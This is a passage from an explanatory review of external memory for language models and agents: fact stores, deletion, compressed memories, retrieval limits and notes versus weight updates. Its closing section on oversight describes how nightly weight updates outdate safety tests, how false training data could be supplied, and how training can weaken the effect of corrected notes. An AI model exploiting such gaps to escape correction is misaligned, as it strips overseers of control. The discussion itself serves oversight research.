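When asked who wrote *Smoke*, the model immediately produced a marker, received "Lisa Unger" and repeated the name. Looking up facts with vectors worked much better than with written queries. With training text and stores taken only from Wikipedia, Co-LMLM, which uses vectors, scored 21.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 5.6% for an LMLM of the same size.

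The advantage over ordinary retrieval is less clear. Co-LMLM beat its twin on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified when the twin was given retrieved passages, but lost to it on TriviaQA and, by a wide margin, on T-REx. When Co-LMLM was given retrieved passages too, it beat the twin on three sets and matched it on T-REx, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

With the store switched off, Co-LMLM scored 9.2% on TriviaQA, about half of the twin's 18.6%. The training therefore kept many, but not all, facts out of the weights. On PopQA the two models scored almost the same without a store, presumably because neither had memorised many facts about obscure subjects.

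### Deleting and correcting entries

Keeping facts out of the weights should make them easier to delete. Both teams tested this with TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictional authors, by removing the store's entries for 5% of the authors. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from those of a model that had never learned about them. The model's other answers were as good as before, whereas a method that removes facts by further training made them worse.

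The test suits these models because the authors' details entered training only as marked facts. A real person's details may also appear in text where the annotators missed them. In a check of 25 Wikipedia documents, Co-LMLM's annotators missed 19 of 723 facts. At that rate, tens of millions of facts in a store of 2.2 billion entries would also appear in unmarked text. The model probably wouldn't memorise Duarte's employer from one missed mention, but the annotators could miss a famous person's details hundreds of times.

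Both papers describe editing a fact as being as simple as deleting one, but their main experiments test only deletion. An LMLM's entries have readable names, so a developer could find "Ines Duarte, employer" and replace the value. Co-LMLM's store has a separate entry for each place in the text where a fact appears. Each key is a vector, and the value might be just "Halden Marine", without Duarte's name. To correct her employer, a developer would have to use the source documents to find all these entries, and any they missed could still come up as the best match. It is also hard to recognise two statements of the same fact in memory stores for agents, but those stores have far fewer entries.

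### Turning a store back into parameters or vectors

Searching takes time and retrieved passages lengthen the context, so some researchers compress the store. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a store that holds the model's vector at every position in a large text, together with the token that came next. To predict a token, software finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one and combines the tokens that followed them into a prediction. Such a store takes about 40 terabytes for 5 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues train a network of 1 billion parameters, or about 4 gigabytes, to imitate these predictions without the search, and mix its output with the model's own prediction. They report a relative improvement of 12.3% on five question sets with Mistral 7B, and the first token arrived 2.5 times as fast as with retrieved passages.

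Han and colleagues' method, ResMem, doesn't need the huge store even for training. Mistral 7B first reads pieces of Wikipedia together with related passages, and software saves its predictions. An added network of about 1.5 billion parameters then learns to adjust the model's predictions so that they come out much the same without the passages. If $z$ contains the model's scores for every possible next token and $s$ the network's adjustments, the final probabilities are

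$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \gamma s)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. On 1/64 of Wikipedia, this reduced the data kept for training from 602 to 32 gigabytes.

ResMem raised the average F1 score over five question sets from 32.83% to 34.48%, and exact matches from 25.91% to 26.74%. In a separate count over all 38,627 questions, ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 correct answers wrong, compared with 633 and 482 for MLP Memory. When the researchers trained both kinds of memory on predictions from the same passages, ResMem's lead was too small to distinguish from zero.

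MLP Memory's relative gain in exact matches was only about 2% in these tests, far below 12.3%, possibly because Han and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia just once, while Wei and colleagues allowed as much computation as a full pass with a 7-billion-parameter model. ResMem's gain of less than one exact match per hundred questions is small for 1.5 billion extra parameters. The compressed store is also made of weights, so a developer would have to retrain it when Duarte changes jobs.

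*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) keeps the store but shrinks what the model receives from it. A frozen network turns each piece of a document into one vector. For each question, a trained module turns all the vectors into 16 new ones, called memory tokens, which go at the start of the context in place of the text. On FactKG, a test of whether claims agree with a knowledge base, Qwen3 8B scored 84.33% with these tokens and 80.43% with the full documents, which took up 108 times as many tokens.

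However, Memorilla's module had trained on examples from every benchmark in the comparison, so it may have learned what the right answers tend to look like as well as how to read the store. Running it with the documents for a different question would show how much of the score depends on the store. On questions about stories, Memorilla did better than retrieved passages at "why" and "how" but worse at "who" and "which". Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that it can lose fine details, which makes it a poor fit for a directory, where the answers are fine details. Unlike ResMem, though, it lets someone remove a document immediately by deleting that document's vectors.

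### Knowing when and what to look up

Even a complete store doesn't help if the model fails to look up the fact it needs. Feldman and colleagues classified 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to PopQA questions and found 45 wrong ones. In 12 of these, the model never looked up the fact in question. For example, when asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. In another 32, the lookup returned the wrong text. Only one error came from misusing a correct result.

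Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 of the 1,399 PopQA answers but made 63 others wrong. Larger models should be better at deciding when to search, but they have also memorised more answers, which can make a search seem unnecessary. An assistant that can answer confidently from memory about Duarte at Halden Marine may not check the directory unless its instructions require it.

### Finding the right entry

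Retrieving the wrong text was by far the most common error, and the risk depends on how the software searches. A lookup by exact key, such as an employee number plus "employer", finds the one matching record or nothing, while a similarity search returns the closest entry it has. When asked who wrote *Rage*, meaning Jonathan Kellerman's novel, Co-LMLM retrieved Bob Woodward's name because he wrote a different book with the same title. LMLM and Co-LMLM both set a minimum similarity score, which can reject poor matches but not a close match to the wrong book. LMLM's written lookups resemble exact keys, but the software compares them by similarity too, so they tolerate paraphrase and can return the wrong entry.

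Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, describe a further limit on searches that use one vector per document. Suppose four people, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, have profiles that list what they like, and each question, such as "Who likes chess?", has two correct answers. If the vectors have two dimensions and equal length, the profiles and questions are all points on a circle. If the profiles are in alphabetical order around it, the two nearest to a question are always neighbours, so a search for the top two can return Ana and Ben, but never Ana and Cleo or Ben and Dan. A different order only changes which two of the six pairs are impossible.

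A third dimension solves the problem for four people, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Weller and colleagues prove that if a search over $n$ documents must be able to return every set of $k$ documents, its vectors need enough dimensions $d$ to satisfy

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

where every correct document must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every incorrect one. With a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, this requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search often uses fewer than 1,000.

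To test real systems, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 profiles and 1,000 "who likes" questions. Leading single-vector models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their first 100 results. They also couldn't fully solve a version with only 46 profiles, even with 20 results per question.

The number of dimensions can't explain this failure. When the researchers optimised the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 profiles, and the models they tested have at least 1,024. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to $k \log n$, where $k$ is the number of correct documents per query and $n$ is the total number of documents, even with the widest possible gap between correct and incorrect documents. For a question with one or two correct answers,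 that number remains manageable with billions of documents. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) attributes more of the problem to training, since a model may fail to learn suitable vectors even where they exist. The theoretical limit therefore matters little for "Who employs Ines Duarte?" and more for requests that combine conditions, such as a list of everyone who has worked at Halden Marine and speaks Portuguese.

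Other methods avoid some of these problems. BM25 scored almost perfectly on the profiles because the questions repeated their exact words, but its score on the small version fell by almost 90% when synonyms replaced those words. Models that keep several vectors per document did much better than single-vector models. Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections a single vector per document would have to be exponentially large, while several vectors of moderate size are enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly after reading the 46 profiles in full, which works well for a short list of candidates but not for a whole archive. A database table of people and their interests would answer all the questions with exact queries, if someone had filled it in.

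Finally, even a perfect search will return any errors in its source. Co-LMLM almost always repeated what the store returned, so a false entry would usually become a false answer. Its annotators can only mark words already in a document, so they can't invent a value, but they don't check whether the document is right or up to date. Each entry links to its source, so a reader can see where a claim came from. To look up Duarte's employer, the firm would still do better to search its own directory than billions of web passages, because someone is responsible for correcting the directory.

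## Whether external stores replace learned skill

A directory is enough to answer "Where does Ines Duarte work?", but an experienced account manager can do more with the same fact. When Duarte moves to Corvo Energy, the manager notices that a draft contract still names Halden Marine, although nobody has asked about her employer. The manager may also work out which of Duarte's former colleagues can sign instead, and will probably handle the renegotiation better than someone who has only read about negotiating. A store that answers every lookup correctly might still not supply these abilities to notice when a fact matters, reason from many facts at once and perform a practised task.

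### The dispute over notes

AI agents already learn on the job to some extent by saving notes on what worked and reading them in later tasks. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that this falls well short of learning. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He gives the example of a child who learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In his comparison with language models, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a new child makes each attempt with only written notes on the last child's mistakes, and no number of such notes would produce a musician.

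The analogy assumes that writing a skill down loses much of it, which is plausible for the saxophone. But unlike each new child, who starts with no musical ability, a model starts most office work with a great deal of relevant training, so the analogy is stronger for tasks unlike anything in that training.

Jack Morris, who led the study that put memorisation at about 3.6 bits per parameter, gives more practical reasons in *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is* (2025). One is that long contexts are slow. In one comparison, a server running a small Llama model produced 10,000 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context per user, but 130 a second with 128,000. Searching a store avoids this slowdown but returns separate passages, so it can miss a conclusion that depends on the whole collection.

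Morris also describes a case where simple training failed badly. His team trained a model on a financial report by the manufacturer 3M until it could reproduce the text perfectly, then asked it for a poem about the company's year. The model replied only, "The passage of a passage is a poem." Morris proposes training on many generated questions and examples instead of the document itself.

Letta, a company that grew out of the MemGPT research project, argued the opposite in December 2025. It says an agent's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights, so improving the context is also a form of learning, which it calls "learning in token space". An agent can take its text to a new model but loses anything trained into the old weights. Letta can therefore reply to Patel that a better model arrives every few months and can use the earlier model's notes, so the notes only have to hold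 what is specific to the job.

Both sides have a commercial interest in this question. Letta offers Letta Code, an agent built around text memory, and Morris ended the talk by announcing a company that will build models people can teach. Their positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Morris expects a system that trains perhaps once a day and still searches for information on every request. Letta concedes that models "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks" and expects developers eventually to train useful notes into the weights.

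*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies what seems to be the main issue, which is that learning from context probably recombines abilities the model already has. If so, notes should work well when a job needs familiar abilities and local information, and badly when it needs a new ability.

### Reasoning from facts in context and in weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two routes by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new facts either in its prompt or through finetuning, then asking questions that require it to draw a conclusion. The facts used made-up words so that earlier training couldn't help. In one test, a model that had learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In another,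 it had to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

The model usually did better with the facts in its context than after fine-tuning on them. The difference was largest on an existing set of descriptions of fictional celebrities, where the model had to pick the name that matched a description. It was nearly perfect with the descriptions in context and scored close to zero after fine-tuning. The near-zero score exaggerates the problem, because guessing among four names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower than that because it consistently chose wrong names that it had learned to produce as answers in training. On a larger set of related facts, context had a moderate advantage, which almost disappeared for categories about which the model had read only one fact.

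Lampinen and colleagues also closed much of the gap by using more compute during training. They had a model read the facts in context and write down what followed from them, then added those conclusions to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text often did better than putting the facts in context. A small experiment with procedures gave similar results. The model had to apply invented rules, similar to those for derivatives in calculus, in new combinations. It did better with the examples in context than after fine-tuning on them, especially when there were few examples.

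*Latent learning* (2025) suggests that a model may be able to reuse information more flexibly from a stored record of an experience than from its weights, where the information may stay tied to the task or format in which the model first met it. This would help explain why Elhelo and colleagues found facts that a model could use in one question format but not in another.

Training can also teach a model to reason from facts in its weights. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then rewarded it for reaching correct answers after written reasoning. On questions that combined two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its context. The improvement carried over to a second set of facts that the reasoning training had not covered. Adding written conclusions to the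 training text, by contrast, helped only with the facts those conclusions were about. Questions that strictly reversed a fact remained much harder. The model could only propose answers and check each one against what it remembered, and its checks were unreliable.

In these experiments the researchers put the facts into the context themselves, so the results don't show that a search would have found them. A search for passages similar to "Can we still send the contract to Duarte?" may find the passage about her new employer but not the clause that makes it relevant. Even with the right text in the context, reasoning is harder than recall, as Ren and colleagues found when they tested implied questions. Retrieval therefore seems to help less with multi-step questions than with recall, although the evidence is mostly indirect.

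### A robot arm with and without its notes

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared written notes with training on a simulated task in which a robot arm had to get within 5 centimetres of a cube. Google's Gemma 4 31B used the camera image to choose where the arm should go, and ordinary control software moved it there. The model wrote a lesson after each attempt. At the start of a new attempt, software retrieved the lessons and images from past attempts that looked similar. The model succeeded 49% of the time with this memory and 22% without it.

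Tu, who works at Nikon's research company in the United States, then trained four LoRA adapters on the moves of the model with memory. They differed in whether they also learned to write out the model's reasoning, the gist of the retrieved lessons, both or neither. Tu registered the hypotheses and tests before any training. The adapter trained on everything was supposed to beat the one trained only on moves by at least 10 points, and to reach at least 36.2%, or 70% of the success rate then on record for the model with memory. Tu also expected it to do nearly as well without notes as another adapter did with them. These are the success rates in percent, from 100 attempts each:

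| Training | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 48 |
| Moves | 25 | 53 |
| Moves and reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Moves and lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Moves, reasoning and lessons | 26 | 53 |

None of the three expectations held. The adapter trained on everything beat the one trained on moves by only one point and fell well short of 36.2%. In the registered comparison between notes and training, the adapter with notes won by 49% to 26%. In the cleanest comparison, which Tu had not registered as a main test, adding notes to the same weights raised success from 15% to 49%.

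The one-point difference is weak evidence on its own. Tu calculated that the test had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and so withdrew the claim that memory can move into the weights but did not declare it false. The comparison was also narrow, because even the adapter trained only on moves was copying a model that had used its memory to choose them. The column without notes is a better guide. It shows that success stayed close to the untrained model's 22% whatever the training included, although that 22% came from a separate run with different starting positions.

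Tu's explanation is that training taught the model the average correction, while notes supplied the right correction for each situation. With each of the four adapters, the model shifted its aim by a similar amount on every attempt, but with notes the shift varied much more. More training data or larger adapters might have changed this, but Tu tested neither. On a second, harder reaching task, notes raised success only from 14% to 20%, an increase that could be due to chance.

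This is a rather weak test of skill, because the control software handled the movement and the notes corrected the model's aim. Giving the model these notes resembles telling a trained driver about an unfamiliar junction more than teaching someone to drive.

### Different parts of one experience

Whether an external store can replace learned skill may depend on what the experience contains. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, studied agents that operate phone apps. They split each agent's past attempts into four kinds of item and supplied each kind either as notes or through training. The table gives the difference in success on new tasks on a simulated phone, averaged over three models. A positive number means training worked better.

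| Kind of item | Example | Training minus notes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Locator | Where the search field is | +4.9 |
| Lesson | An action that failed and the one that then worked | +1.5 |
| State fact | A condition that must hold before an action succeeds | −4.1 |
| Procedure | A short sequence of steps | −4.2 |

Items that recur across many tasks and don't depend on the current screen worked better in the weights. Storing each kind of item where it worked better raised success by an average of 3.5 points over storing everything in the better single place. The advantage for lessons was uncertain, and Tu found that lessons helped only as notes, so the result for lessons may not carry over to other tasks.

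Procedures did better as notes, which is surprising because they are the items closest to a practised skill. But they rarely came up outside one family of tasks, so the agent had little chance to practise them. When Wu and colleagues increased the training eightfold, the balance moved 3.5 points towards the weights, which is most of the average gap. This fits the idea that people follow written steps for rare jobs and stop needing them for common ones.

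### Puzzles that keep coming back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests agents on a series of grid puzzles, each with a hidden rule for turning one coloured grid into another. An agent sees a grid and can request up to eight worked examples, with a penalty of one unit for each. Every wrong answer also adds a penalty of one unit, and an agent that gives eight wrong answers fails and receives a penalty of 16. The series contains 25 puzzles, and each appears eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. An agent that remembers the rule can solve a returning puzzle without a penalty.

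To separate learning from ability, Lenton and colleagues ran each agent again with its memory wiped before every grid. If $U_0$ is the share of the budget that the wiped agent spends, $U$ the share that the agent with memory spends, and $U^{*}$ what the agent would spend with perfect memory after its first encounter with each puzzle, the share it has learned is

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^{*}}$$

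If the three figures are 40%, 26% and 5%, for instance, the agent has learned 14/35, or 0.4 of what it could have.

Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in three publicly available agent programs. When the agents chose what to remember, they saved at most 1.7 points of the budget. The researchers then told them to write a Python program for each puzzle, check it against the worked examples, store it, and run it first when the puzzle returned. With these instructions, the agents learned 17% to 62% of what they could have learned. Keeping the programs saved 7.6 to 13.3 points of the budget.

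The failures had ordinary causes. In the agent program prime-agent, a note lasts beyond the current session only if the model marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions. Another program, openclaw, promotes a memory only after several searches have found it, which never happened. The third, hermes-agent, loaded its notes almost every time, but most of them were general advice. The test setup also contributed. Some of prime-agent's tools failed to load and openclaw's memory search mostly didn't work, but partial reruns with these parts working changed little.

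Notes written in words did help when the agent saw the right one. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, saved a rule for each of the 25 puzzles, but prime-agent showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before the puzzle appeared. The model used 10.6% of the budget when those notes included the current puzzle's rule and 23.7% when they didn't, about as much as with no memory. For hermes-agent, the blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) emphasizes that the agent did worse on puzzles that had their own notes. That probably reflects which puzzles got notes, since hermes-agent reviews its notes after long struggles and so would write more about hard puzzles.

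*Continual Learning Bench*, which covers six fields including software engineering and disease forecasting, found a similar weakness in dedicated memory systems. Agents that used them did worse than agents that simply kept earlier work in the context.

The most useful part of Lenton and colleagues' study for Patel's argument concerns puzzles that the agents had never seen. They had GLM-5.3 Flash teach a weaker model, Qwen3.5 9B, either through notes or through training. In the training version, Qwen attempted the puzzles, GLM wrote what it would have done at each step, and a LoRA adapter learned to imitate those replies. The table gives the percentage of its spending that Qwen saved compared with the same system without memory or training:

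| What Qwen had | New grids for familiar puzzles | Unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| Saved worked examples | 37 | −1 |
| Saved programs, run automatically | 65 | 3 |
| GLM's notes and programs, with instructions | 34 | −5 |
| All of GLM's files in every prompt | 64 | 2 |
| Training on GLM's replies | 57 | 29 |

Text helped as much as training on familiar puzzles, provided it reached the model, but only training helped substantially on unfamiliar ones. GLM's own notes saved it about 8% on unfamiliar puzzles, a small but measurable amount. Lenton and colleagues also gave GLM a library of the many basic operations that the puzzles share. GLM used the functions in fewer than one attempt in ten, and the library saved nothing.

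Some of the gain from training came from Qwen learning to give readable answers. Before training, it often failed to do so in prime-agent, where it solved only 18 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 31 when prompted directly. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. The comparison between training and files was also uneven, because the training used 21 million tokens of GLM's replies and the files contained about 89,000. Qwen also had an expert correcting every move, unlike the worker Patel describes, who improves by examining failures alone. When the researchers trained Qwen only on whether it had won, it did not learn reliably.

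The first author works for Unify, which builds agent systems, but none of the three agent programs is Unify's. Most runs used fairly small models, and a stronger model might choose better notes without instructions.

### Training a model to use notes

The two routes can also work together, with facts in the notes and the skill of using them in the weights. Engram, a company that sells this kind of training, tested the combination in November 2026 on three collections of documents (*Learning in a world of notes*, 2026): the files of a fictional law firm, the data warehouse of a fictional office-supplies business and Engram's own workspace. A separate agent wrote notes on each collection. Engram then trained open-weight models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalising cost, while the notes stayed fixed.

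Suppose a new engineer asks which setup instructions are out of date. To answer well, the model must find the current version in the notes and then open the original document to check the details. Training raised accuracy on new questions of this kind by 7 to 20 points, compared with the same model using the same notes and a carefully optimised prompt. The trained models also beat frontier models that had the notes. Training cost 5 to 30% as much as writing the notes.

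The best evidence that the models had learned a skill is that a model trained on the original notes still did better than an untrained one after edits to the notes amounting to 23 million tokens. If it had mainly memorised the notes, most of that advantage should have disappeared. However, the questions came from the same collections as the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill would carry over to a different firm.

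The study kept the team's knowledge in text, even though Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram's own business premise as putting that knowledge directly into a model's weights. Letta has been moving towards the same arrangement from the opposite direction, and since June 2026 it has described models that it trains by reinforcement learning to write and organise notes.

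### Oversight of notes and of changing weights

People need to be able to check what an agent has learned, and notes make this easier. Letta points out that people can read a text memory, compare two versions and restore an earlier one. *Told what to keep, they keep it*, a blog post by an AI agent, gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude, playing a Pokémon game, relied on a wrong note about which side of a mountain a building was on and turned back. A later review corrected the note by checking it against the session record, and Claude then reached the next city.

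A change to the weights can't be proofread like this. Letta argues that finding a problem in new weights takes systematic testing, and that developers can't repeat their careful pre-release evaluation every time an agent learns something. If an agent's weights change every night, its pre-release safety tests were run on a model that its users no longer have. Training on many people's data also risks passing one user's information to another, as both Letta and Lenton and colleagues mention. Morris had no answer when an audience member asked what would happen if a malicious user supplied false training data, and had no established way to stop a company's old policy from resurfacing after a one-line change.

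Notes don't remove the testing problem, however. Letta observes that the same model can behave like two different agents when it has different contexts, so tests of a new model don't cover that model with a year of notes either. But a tester can remove the notes and get back the model that passed. Developers can do something similar with weights if they keep each update separate. Lenton and colleagues saved every version of their adapter and could restore the model from any point in its training, though they still couldn't read what an adapter had learned.

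Combining the two routes may weaken the control that notes provide. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, a retrieved note changed an agent's next action in 42% of the steps they tested. After they trained the agent on the same items, the figure fell to between 15 and 22% for the three kinds of item they reported. The trained agent may already do what the note recommends, which would be harmless. But it may also respond less to its notes, and then correcting a note would no longer reliably correct the agent's behaviour. Researchers could test this by training an agent on one set of instructions, changing the notes to contradict them, and seeing which the agent follows.
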